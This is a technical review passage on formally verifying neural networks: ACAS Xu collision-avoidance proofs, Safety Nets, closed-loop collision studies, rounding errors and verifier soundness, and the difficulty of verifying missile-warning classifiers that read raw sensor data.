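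Damour and colleagues introduced this method in 2021. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divides the input space into boxes whose edges lie at the table's grid values. A verifier then computes which advisories the network can give anywhere in a box and compares them with the table's. If the verifier cannot show that the two are consistent, the table entries for that box go into the Safety Net. In operation, the system first checks whether the current situation falls in a stored box, and runs the network only if it does not.

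A fast bound-propagation program, DeepPoly, checked the boxes first, and two solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then checked the ones it could not decide. To keep the task manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed τ at zero and the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. Their two best networks agreed with the table about 95% and 96% of the time, and the stored entries took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

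A proof failure does not make this design less safe. If the verifier runs out of time on a box, the system uses the table there, and the only downside is that it needs more memory. A very poor network could still be part of a correct system, although it would save little space.

In August 2026 Christensen and colleagues published the first open-source Safety Nets. They used two simplified systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They replaced the formal proofs with a test that ran the networks on every grid point in the tables and stored the points the networks got wrong.

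| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored table entries | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A mebibyte (MiB) is about 5% larger than a megabyte. Both systems would fit in the 512 megabytes of a recent flight management computer. They respond in well under a thousandth of a second.

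Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that a full lookup table needs, but the comparison is misleading because HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than the real systems. HCAS, for example, fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and its 40 tables contain about 2.2 million situations in total. Recording the best advisory for each situation takes one byte, so a plain list would take up about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the HCAS Safety Net. The list for VCAS would take up about 35 MiB, less than a sixth of the size of the VCAS Safety Net.

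Such a list would also give the same guarantee. Christensen and colleagues trained their final networks to reproduce only the winning advisory, not the scores, and their system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point before looking it up. At present, the networks save no memory. A more compact way of storing the exceptions could shrink the VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB, which is smaller than the one-byte list. The networks might also save memory on the full system, where Christensen and colleagues expect around 1.2 billion situations for each part of the ACAS Xu table, but nobody has tried it on that scale.

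The switch from boxes to points also weakens the guarantee, because the 2021 method proved agreement throughout a continuous region, while the 2026 method proves it only at grid points and rounding determines the advisory everywhere else. The table is an incomplete specification because it contains no answer for situations between its entries. According to Christensen and colleagues, the original table-based systems interpolated between the scores of neighbouring entries, whereas Boniol and colleagues describe a system that picks the nearest entry. The two rules can produce different advisories from the same table.

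### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues question whether ACAS Xu needs a network. In April 2026 they showed that its table can be made small enough for an aircraft computer without changing any advisory.

They used binary decision diagrams, which resemble flow charts of yes-or-no questions that end in an answer. The order of the questions affects the diagram's size. Suppose the answer is "yes" when x and y are both true, or when y and z are both true. A diagram that starts with x needs a question about y on both branches, while one that starts with y can stop at once if y is false and otherwise needs only x and z. When two branches continue identically, the diagram stores that part once and points to it from both places. Large areas of the ACAS Xu table contain the same advisory, so much of the diagram can be shared.

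Each table covers 41 distances, 39 directions, 39 headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values of τ, or 89.8 million situations in all. Boniol and colleagues encoded each situation as 30 binary digits. They numbered the grid values so that neighbouring ones differ in only one digit, which lets nearby situations share more of the diagram. For one table, testing the digits in a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

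The best order put the digits for τ at or near the end, which suggests that τ influences the advisory less than the other inputs do. Boniol and colleagues conclude that splitting the neural networks by τ may not have been the best choice.

Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8, so all five together take up about 12 megabytes, which is more than the 45 networks need but far below the 120-megabyte target. The diagrams make no errors, and on a desktop computer they took an average of 0.45 microseconds per advisory, compared with 1.58 for the networks. Boniol and colleagues checked the program generated from the diagrams against every entry in the tables.

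The diagrams record the best advisory but not the scores. This is a serious limitation because ACAS Xu needs the scores to handle several intruders or imprecise sensors, so the diagrams can't replace the table in those cases. Adding the scores would take about 15 more digits and make the diagrams much larger. The 2026 Safety Nets networks don't reproduce the scores either, so they have the same limitation.

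A decision diagram also makes it easy to check a property of the table. One diagram describes the situations to which the property applies, and another describes the allowed advisories. A program combines them with the diagram of the table and looks for a situation where the property applies but the table gives a forbidden advisory. If it finds none, the property holds for every entry. Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties this way, on a separate table for each previous advisory.

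| Property | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | fails | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| 3, 4, 6, 9 and 10 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| 5 | holds | holds | fails | holds | fails |
| 7 | holds | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| 8 | does not apply | holds | does not apply | does not apply | does not apply |

The properties and the table conflict less than the failures suggest. Boniol and colleagues take the failures as evidence of a conflict and ask whether the properties or the table should count as the truth. But properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the researchers must have tested something else, perhaps whether the advisory was "clear of conflict". In the 2017 paper, properties 5 to 10 each apply to only one previous advisory, and each holds on the table for that advisory.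 Properties 5 and 7 fail only on tables for which Katz and colleagues never proposed them. For example, if a weak right turn is already under way, continuing it might be enough to avoid the intruder in property 5.

Properties 7 and 8 hold on the relevant tables but fail on the networks, so both counterexamples are probably errors that the networks introduced. Some doubt remains because the tables seem to be a different edition from the one used for training.

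Decision diagrams can also handle properties that relate one input to another, whereas the original ten only set separate limits on each. Boniol and colleagues added an eleventh property for an intruder that is "approaching the ownship from behind at a lower speed". It requires "clear of conflict" when the intruder is at least 8,500 feet behind, on nearly the same heading and no faster than the ownship. The property holds on all five tables. But an intruder that is behind and slower is falling back, not approaching, so the property is much easier to satisfy than its description suggests. The proof is correct, but a reader who relied on the description would think it covered a more dangerous situation.

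### What aviation regulators would accept

Under existing standards for aircraft software, such as DO-178C, engineers write down requirements and then show that the software meets them. Machine learning fits this process badly because much of a network's behaviour comes from data. Developers have still fitted some learned systems into it, including one that recognises runway signs, but according to Christensen and colleagues this has worked only up to level C, on a scale where level A is the most critical. A wrong collision-avoidance advisory could be catastrophic, so ACAS Xu would need stronger evidence.

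The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out what such evidence might look like in a concept paper, which is guidance and not a regulation. Issue 02, from 2024, adds steps for training a model and checking the training to the usual development process. Three of its objectives matter most here:

- LM-04 asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on its training data.
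- LM-10 asks for a check of the trained model against its requirements.
- IMP-11 asks for the same check on the version that will run on the aircraft.

The paper also calls for evidence that the model is stable throughout its operational design domain, the full set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Proofs of the ten properties would be part of that evidence, but they cover only selected regions and requirements.

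*A Safety Net* gives a more complete argument. If the table is the specification and the combined system matches it at every grid point, engineers have checked every requirement in the table. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies all three objectives. It also avoids the usual statistical limits on errors with new inputs, which EASA acknowledges are too loose for large networks. In effect, machine learning becomes data compression. Engineers train and test the networks on the same full set of grid points, which is normally bad practice but is acceptable when the aim is to memorise a finite table. Developers of missile-warning classifiers have no such table, so they could not make this argument.

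The argument also applies only at the grid points listed in the table. The 2026 Safety Nets guarantee the right advisory only there, but EASA asks about the whole operational design domain. Agreement with the table does not show whether rounding to the nearest point is acceptable in between.

EASA has since released a proposed Issue 03, which covers AI in general and renumbers the objectives. It splits LM-04 into two objectives, one for a limit that developers derive in advance and one for a limit that they establish by testing the finished model. Christensen and colleagues consider this an advantage for Safety Nets, which can meet the second objective. But they say that statistical limits are still too loose to meet the first for large networks, so the split could leave applicants with an objective they cannot meet.

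A joint working group of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a fuller standard for machine learning in aviation, called AS6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Researchers have already drafted a certification case for an ACAS Xu Safety Net, linking each piece of evidence to the standard's planned objectives. In August 2026, however, Christensen and colleagues still described AS6983 as forthcoming, and the proposed Issue 03 was open for consultation.

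## What the ACAS Xu proofs do not show

Even if engineers have chosen a property well and a verifier reports that it holds, the aircraft may still collide, because the property covers a single decision and an encounter involves dozens. The network on board may behave slightly differently from the one in the proof, because computers round numbers. The verifier's report may also be wrong, because the verifier can have bugs.

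### From one decision to a whole encounter

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning they concern the network alone. Property 3 rules out "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and approaching head-on, but any turn satisfies it, even one in the wrong direction. Whether a turn prevents a collision depends on how quickly the aircraft changes course and on the advisories that follow, which may come from others of the 45 networks.

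Closed-loop analysis covers the network together with the aircraft. The network gives an advisory, the ownship turns for a second, both aircraft move, and their new positions become the inputs to the next decision. The proof must show that no sequence of these steps leads from a safe distance to a near mid-air collision, usually defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and 100 feet of vertical separation. Each decision has five possible outcomes, so a one-minute encounter has up to 5⁶⁰ (about 10⁴²) possible sequences of advisories.

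The first studies kept this manageable by holding most of the variables constant. In 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer guaranteed the safety of HCAS, the simplified turning system, but only for an ownship flying at a constant 200 feet per second and an intruder at 185. According to Bak and Tran, the analysis divided the possible situations into 74 million cells and took 227 hours of processor time. The method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilots who respond slowly.

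Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (2021), analyzed the actual prototype networks, but in only ten encounters, such as a head-on approach and an intruder catching up from behind. Speeds and headings were fixed, and only the ownship's starting position could vary, by 100 feet in each direction with the program NNV, and by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other with nnenum. Both programs found all ten encounters safe. The aircraft stayed at the same altitude throughout, so the analysis involved only five of the 45 networks.

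### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran wanted to cover every encounter at every speed the networks were trained for. Their assumptions all favour the system. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies in a straight line, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory immediately and turns at exactly the advised rate. A real system has to cope with much worse, but it should at least be safe under these conditions.

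Before each decision, their method rounds, or quantizes, the relative position, headings and speeds to values on a grid and passes these to the unchanged network. Since the network then has only finitely many inputs, a program can run it on each one and check what it advises, without bound propagation or splitting of ReLUs. The amount of work therefore grows with the number of inputs but depends little on the size of the network.

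The search then runs backwards from the collisions. Suppose two aircraft end up 300 feet apart and the last advisory was a strong right turn. One second earlier, the ownship's heading was three degrees further left and both aircraft were slightly further back along their paths. The program calculates the exact set of such earlier states. For every rounded state in that set, it runs each network that could have been in use, and it keeps only the states where the advisory would have been a strong right turn. It then goes back another second. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision. If every branch runs out of states before that, the rounded system is safe.

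The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Four squares cover the area within 500 feet of the intruder, and there are 11 speed ranges for the ownship, 12 for the intruder and 240 headings. Each combination can have five last advisories and two kinds of vertical motion (level flight or a shrinking vertical gap), which gives

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

groups of collisions to trace back.

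A collision in the rounded system might be an effect of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replay each one with the original networks and unrounded inputs. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the program halves the grid steps and searches again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

The first grid needed no refinement. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and collisions also occurred with the original networks.

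### A collision that the networks caused

In one of these encounters, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, while the ownship flies at 114. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. A calculation from their starting positions shows that they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. Instead, the networks turn the ownship right until it is back in the intruder's path.

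| Time | Distance | Advisory | Ownship's total turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | clear of conflict | 0° |
| 7 s | 54,540 ft | weak right | 0° |
| 17 s | 44,683 ft | weak right | 15° |
| 37 s | 24,891 ft | weak right | 45° |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | strong right | 70.5° |
| 61 s | 254 ft | strong right | 88.5° |

Every advisory in this sequence, from the seventh second to the end, is a turn, so a property like "do not advise clear of conflict when an intruder is approaching" would hold at each step.

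In another case, the networks advise a turn almost as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. The lookup table covers the same distances as the networks, so it may well have this problem too. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results don't show how many of the collisions come from the compression and how many from the original logic.

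Many of the collisions involve a slow ownship and a very fast intruder. Some of these encounters may be unrealistic, because an intruder at 1,100 feet per second exceeds the 600-knot limit in the 2020 standard. But Bak and Tran also found a collision with an intruder at 390 feet per second, or about 230 knots. In that encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship and the angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

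Random simulation would have been a poor way to find such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at a constant altitude and got an average of 17 collisions per batch. When the vertical gap was shrinking, the average was 0.07. The slowest intruder in any simulated collision flew at 928 feet per second, so the 150 million constant-altitude simulations found no collisions below that speed, where the 390-foot case lies.

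Simple geometry suggests that a few thousand of the 1.5 million encounters would have ended in a collision if both aircraft had flown straight on. With the networks, 17 did, so the networks prevented more than 99% of the collisions. They do well by the usual measure of a collision-avoidance system, which compares the number of collisions with and without it, but that measure does not show that some of the remaining collisions would not have happened without the system.

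Bak and Tran proved safety across a range of speeds in only one case, for an ownship flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Its practical value is small, because nearly all of that range is above the standard's speed limit. It also applies only to the rounded system, and it checks the distance between the aircraft once a second, though they can close by as much as 2,400 feet in that time. Just below the proven range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks again allowed a collision, though only barely, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart when they reached the same altitude.

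For comparison with the HCAS study, Bak and Tran also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. In 61 seconds, they proved that the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks was safe at those speeds. The earlier guarantees are therefore consistent with the later collisions. The system is safe in many encounters, and the studies that reported safety covered only a small part of the whole range.

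### Follow-up work on closed-loop safety

All these collisions involve the prototype networks, which no aircraft relies on, and are not direct evidence about the official ACAS Xu. They also do not refute the proofs of the ten properties.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into a series of eight tests, from one in which a single variable can change to one in which all of them can. They judged the last to be out of reach of existing tools, unless the verifier rounds the inputs as Bak and Tran did. They also dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. In a million random encounters at the same altitude, they recorded eight collisions with a straight-flying intruder and between 411 and 599 with one that kept turning. (These figures treat their rates as percentages, as the column headings do. The table captions give them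 as rates per million, which would mean less than one collision in a million runs.)

Researchers have repaired some of the networks, but to fix a different fault. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to retrain 34 networks that violate property 2. The original training data were unavailable, so the researchers used random inputs and the old network's scores for them. This keeps a repaired network close to the old one except where the old one violated the property, so there is little reason to expect fewer collisions.

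A more promising approach is to derive the open-loop property from a proof about the aircraft. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) applies this to networks that advise climbs and descents. An earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues, in a logic designed for physical systems, describes a set of manoeuvres that keep the aircraft safe. If a verifier can show that the network always chooses from that set, the aircraft stay safe indefinitely, and the verifier does not have to follow their motion. The ten ACAS Xu properties came from engineering judgement, so satisfying all of them does not imply that the aircraft stay safe.

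Both approaches need equations for everything that happens between one decision and the next. A few lines of equations are enough for two aircraft in steady flight. In a missile-warning system, what happens after an alarm depends on duty officers and political leaders, and nobody has equations for how they will act.

### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a mathematical function with exact weights and sums. But a computer stores each value with a fixed number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. This rounding affects the verifier's calculations as well as the network's.

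The errors are usually tiny, but they can add up to something large. For example, a unit might add 16,777,216, an input x between 0 and 1, and −16,777,216. The exact sum is x. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so adding x to 16,777,216 changes nothing and the final result is 0. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, they cancel and the result is x. The same network can therefore give different answers on two machines that add in different orders, and a verifier that uses one order may prove a property that doesn't hold on a machine that uses the other.

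Katz and colleagues acknowledged this gap in Reluplex, whose soundness they proved only for exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard, and separately Zombori and colleagues in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, later showed that, because of rounding errors, a network can violate a property that a verifier has declared proved. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) still lists such errors among the main reasons not to trust a verifier's result without checking it.

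Training does not normally produce weights like the ones in the example, and an ACAS Xu property that holds by a wide margin will still hold despite errors in the seventh digit. A proof is doubtful when the two best scores are almost equal, or when somebody has built the network to deceive. Deliberate deception would be a serious concern for a government that bought a warning classifier from a supplier it did not fully trust.

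A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers state that it remains sound in this respect on an ordinary processor, but they make no such statement about graphics processors, which it also uses for speed. Even careful rounding only ensures a correct result about the network as computed in exact arithmetic. Since 2025, researchers have paid more attention to the network as deployed, whose output depends on the precision of the hardware and the order of its operations. A guarantee for that network has to cover every precision and order the hardware might use, unless these are fixed in advance.

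Bak and Tran's method partly avoids the rounding problem because it runs the network instead of analyzing it. Its results therefore already include the network's rounding, as long as the aircraft computes in exactly the same way.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs that sometimes give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues list the main-track answers from the 2026 competition that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

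| Program | Rejected answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on hidden counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 1 on ACAS Xu, 3 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT networks |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on altered images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
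| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | hidden counterexamples |

The other five programs, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

These numbers combine two kinds of error with very different consequences. Anyone can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such simple check for a false proof. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, so its 955 rejected answers are little evidence of whether its proofs are sound.

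The count can also be too low. When programs disagree, the organisers require the one that reports a violation to produce a counterexample. If no program produces one, a false "proved" goes unnoticed. SobolBox, for example, samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, and if it finds no violation, it may report the property as proved. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. The organisers still accepted 115 of them on ACAS Xu, because the properties happened to be true. They rejected only two of the program's answers in the whole main track.

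In earlier years the check on counterexamples allowed small violations of the stated limits to make up for rounding. As a result, a true property could be counted as false, and two programs with opposite answers could both be right under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required the input to satisfy its limits exactly, then ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and checked the outputs. If the outputs missed the required limits by no more than 0.0001, the program that reported the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise a program that had reported a proof. They concede that the standard software rounds too, so in borderline cases the verdict still depends on the software they chose.

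The competition needs problems whose answers are known beforehand to catch false proofs. The 3-SAT networks, built from formulas with known solutions, are one such set, and SoundnessBench, the set with hidden counterexamples, is another. On SoundnessBench's 60 problems, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39, NeuralSAT 13 and PyRAT 7. PyRAT left the problems it could not solve undecided, so none of its answers were rejected. For a safety case, that is much better than solving more problems but having some answers rejected, as NeuralSAT did.

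### Proofs that another program can check

Testing verifiers on known problems can expose bugs but cannot rule them out. Verifying a verifier would be very hard because it contains so much code. It is easier to have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check.

Marabou's certificates are proofs of this kind. The checker confirms that each split covers both possibilities, active and inactive. For each final case, the certificate contains a multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and tests whether the sum can be zero within the known bounds. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

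Take again the two-unit network with x between −1 and 1, and the claim that y stays below 1.5. In the case where the first unit is active, three of the equations are

y − p⁺ − q⁺ = 0, p⁺ − p = 0 and p − x = 0.

With a multiplier of 1 for each, they add up to

y − q⁺ − x = 0.

In any counterexample, y would have to be at least 1.5. But x is at most 1 and q⁺ is at most 0, so the left side is at least 0.5 and cannot be zero. The checker can do these sums in exact fractions, without information about how the solver found the multipliers.

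The limit on q⁺ needs its own proof. It follows from the ReLU because the second unit's sum is never positive in this case. Such intermediate results are called lemmas, and a solver generates many of them. For the ACAS Xu problems that Isac and colleagues compared, a certificate contained an average of 302,000 lemmas and final cases.

Most of these were unnecessary. Isac and colleagues trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest, which reduced the average to 59,000. They also look for lemmas that a contradiction uses but does not need. In the example, the sum exceeds zero by 0.5, so they could delete any lemma that contributed less than that. The limit on q⁺ has to stay, because without it q⁺ could be as high as 1 and the sum could fall to −0.5. This second step reduced the average to 53,000. The time to check a certificate fell from 66 seconds to 8, while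 the solver took about 11% longer.

Memory had been a bigger obstacle than time. Isac and colleagues tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, allowing 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours for each of the 180 problems. Without any deletion, the solver ran out of memory on 57 problems. With only the first step, it never ran out of memory and produced certificates for 107 of the 135 properties that hold. Adding the second step made the certificates smaller but reduced their number to 104. So even for the ACAS Xu networks, about a fifth of the true properties had no certificate, although α,β-CROWN settles each of them in seconds.

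On one problem, the original version either ran out of memory or produced a certificate that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect rounding errors were the cause. The check is useful because without it the user would have seen only the word "proved".

Certificates are harder to produce and check for larger networks. The largest network that Isac and colleagues tried has 1,750 ReLUs and classifies handwritten digits, and they had to divide each problem into nine parts. Before the deletions, checking a certificate for it took an average of 27 minutes, longer than the solver needed to produce it. The certificate-producing version of Marabou runs reasonably well on only four of the competition's benchmarks, all of which they included. None involved colour photographs or a network as large as VGG-16. The competition's organisers describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal.

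A certificate removes the need to trust the solver's arithmetic, but it covers only the network as computed without rounding. Engineers would still have to show that the rounded network on the aircraft's computer stays close enough to the exact one for the property to hold.

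## Classifiers that read raw infrared, radar and satellite data

The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers that other equipment has computed. A classifier that reads images or radar echoes directly from missile-warning sensors receives thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

### How missile warning works

A large rocket burns for a few minutes after launch, and its exhaust plume is hot enough for an infrared satellite to detect from 36,000 kilometres away. The United States began launching its Defense Support Program satellites in 1970 to detect these plumes. Each satellite rotated once every ten seconds, sweeping its detectors across the Earth. The US Space Force has now retired the last two, as Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, and is preparing to field a new warning architecture. Some of the new work is at an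 early stage. Singsit (2026) reports in *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* that the contractor Kratos has completed a System Requirements Review for the Resilient Missile Warning and Tracking programme. Such a review normally comes before detailed design.

The plume disappears when the engine stops. Large ground radars pick up the missile later, once it rises above their horizon. They use radio echoes instead of heat, so something that misleads the satellites is unlikely to mislead the radars too. But an intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, and waiting for the radars uses up much of that time.

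*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's American warning systems as semi-automated: they detect and track possible launches, but human operators interpret the information and judge whether there is a threat.

### Current plans for AI

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, wants AI to do more of this work. In September 2026 it asked companies for software called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine (Peck 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The software would combine live video, satellite images, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports. DIU says it needs this because existing tools have difficulty separating objects that are close together, tracking emerging threats and keeping threat models current.

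Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software would issue alerts with confidence scores. The alerts could go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or directly to an automated process.

The request also gives a data rate of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. An uncompressed infrared frame of 512 by 512 pixels is about half a megabyte at two bytes per pixel, so the normal rate would allow less than one frame per second. Other systems will therefore probably have compressed or processed most of the input already.

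Contractors have to show that their products are significantly faster and more accurate than existing systems, which they can do by testing. A model's confidence scores do not guarantee that its answers are correct, because a wrong answer can also get a high score.

An earlier DIU request, from February 2026, was for low-cost sensors that can track ballistic and hypersonic missiles and tell decoys from real threats, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. DIU plans to demonstrate the sensors in orbit within two years.

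Supporters hope that AI will reduce false alarms. Agahi gives the example of a program that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so another program could look for unusual sensor readings that indicate a fault. Northrop Grumman has also worked on software to screen out false missile tracks.

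Agahi also warns that a model may detect a launch correctly but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is an attack, and that operators may rely on the model too much. A model can learn to recognise common faults, but its training data will not include false alarms with new causes.

Much of the information outsiders need to judge these plans is secret, including the design of any learned model now in use and how often current systems raise false alarms. Public research data is the best available guide to the size of the verification problem, but it may differ considerably from military data.

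### How large the inputs and networks are

The images in IRSTD-1k, a public collection of infrared images with small, distant targets, are 512 by 512 pixels. A common radar format is the range-Doppler map, a grid of echo strength at each distance and speed. In CARRADA, a public set of car radar recordings, each map covers 256 distances and 64 speeds.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite into a picture of the ground. The standard research dataset, MSTAR, contains 128-by-128-pixel images of military vehicles. EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite photographs for classifying land use, contains 64-by-64-pixel images. SAR and satellite photographs are more useful for finding launchers and watching bases than for detecting a missile in flight.

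| Data | Public example | Size of one input | Numbers per input | Multiple of ACAS Xu's five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared frame | IRSTD-1k | 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 52,000 |
| Range-Doppler map | CARRADA | 256 × 64 | 16,384 | 3,300 |
| SAR image | MSTAR | 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 3,300 |
| Satellite photograph | EuroSAT | 64 × 64, three colours | 12,288 | 2,500 |

From a high orbit, a plume may fill only a pixel or two of an infrared frame, so one frame may not be enough. The classifier needs to see how the spot moves and how its brightness changes. Ten full frames contain 2.6 million numbers. Engineers could reduce this to 10,240 by cropping each frame to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels around a bright spot, but that is still about 2,000 times as many numbers as an ACAS Xu network receives.

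These networks are also larger than the ACAS Xu networks. A-ConvNet, a compact classifier for the MSTAR vehicles, has about 303,000 parameters, 23 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The difference in ReLUs is much greater, about 173,000 compared with 300, because A-ConvNet applies the same weights at many positions in the image. DNA-Net, which finds small targets in infrared images, has about 4.7 million parameters.

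Some proofs are still possible at these sizes, as the competition results for VGG-16 show. But an image property as broad as the most useful ACAS Xu properties would let thousands of pixels vary widely at once, and current methods cannot verify such a property.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The ground radars detected nothing. The usual explanation is that a satellite's infrared sensor picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

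To avoid this problem, the designers had chosen orbits from which the satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a plume would stand out against dark space. The precaution failed that night because the Sun, the clouds and a satellite happened to line up.

An obvious requirement for a new classifier is that it never classify a reflection as a launch. To verify this formally, engineers must state it as a set of inputs and the outputs allowed for them. The ACAS Xu properties define their input regions by a lower and an upper limit on each input, which for an image would mean limits on every pixel.

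Suppose a reflection appears as one bright pixel on a dark background and can be anywhere in the frame. Every pixel is then sometimes dark and sometimes bright, so its limits have to allow both. The only region defined by such limits that contains all the reflections therefore also contains every other image, including those of real launches. A classifier that satisfied the requirement throughout this region would never warn of an attack.

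Using a separate region for each position doesn't solve the problem, because a plume could produce exactly the same frame as a reflection with the same position and brightness. Telling them apart depends on the Sun's position, clouds and how the spot changes over time, and a single frame may show none of these. A sequence of frames shows more, but somebody would still have to express the difference between a plume and a moving glint as limits on thousands of pixel values.

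Engineers could write some simpler properties for infrared data. For example, if every pixel stays below the sensor's normal noise level, the classifier should not report a launch. Charged particles sometimes light up a single pixel in a single frame, so another property could require that adding one such flash to a harmless sequence does not produce an alarm.

The second property is easier to verify because only one pixel changes at a time, but every pixel needs its own check. If each check took ten seconds, covering all 262,144 pixels of one frame would take a single machine about 30 days, and the result would apply only to one recorded sequence.

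A range-Doppler map is more promising because each cell corresponds to a physical distance and speed. An engineer could require the classifier not to report a missile when all the cells above a certain speed contain only noise. This property isn't quite right, because the radar measures only how fast an object moves towards or away from it, and a missile crossing its line of sight can appear slow. The property also leaves thousands of low-speed cells free to take almost any value, so verifying it would be like verifying ACAS Xu property 7, which covers every direction and distance, but with thousands of inputs instead of five.

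In SAR images and satellite photographs, a pixel's position corresponds to a place on the ground, but no range of pixel values defines a missile launcher. Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* that the same vehicle can also look very different in SAR images taken from different angles.

A property can also describe a change to an image instead of the image's content. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) tests an Airbus prototype against three common types of image change. A uniform change in brightness adds the same amount to every pixel, so a single number describes it however large the image is. A similar property could cover an infrared sensor whose calibration drifts. The researchers still found it a significant challenge to scale verification, and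 they left simultaneous changes in brightness and contrast for later work. Such a property starts from a particular image, so it cannot define what a reflection is.

### Certified results on satellite and radar images

Few researchers have published formal guarantees for classifiers that read raw infrared, radar or satellite data, and apparently none have done so for an infrared missile classifier. The clearest result on satellite images is in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, where Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained networks on EuroSAT to certify their own answers.

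Their method needs a limit on how quickly the scores can change. Let fⱼ(x) be the score of the winning class j for image x, and let Kⱼᵢ be the fastest rate at which the difference between the scores of classes i and j can change as the image changes. The answer cannot change within a distance ε if

fⱼ(x) > fᵢ(x) + ε·Kⱼᵢ

for every other class i. If this fails for any class, the network rejects the image. The check takes little more time than an ordinary run of the network, because the researchers calculate the limits from the weights and not separately for each image. These limits can be loose, in which case the network rejects images that are in fact robust.

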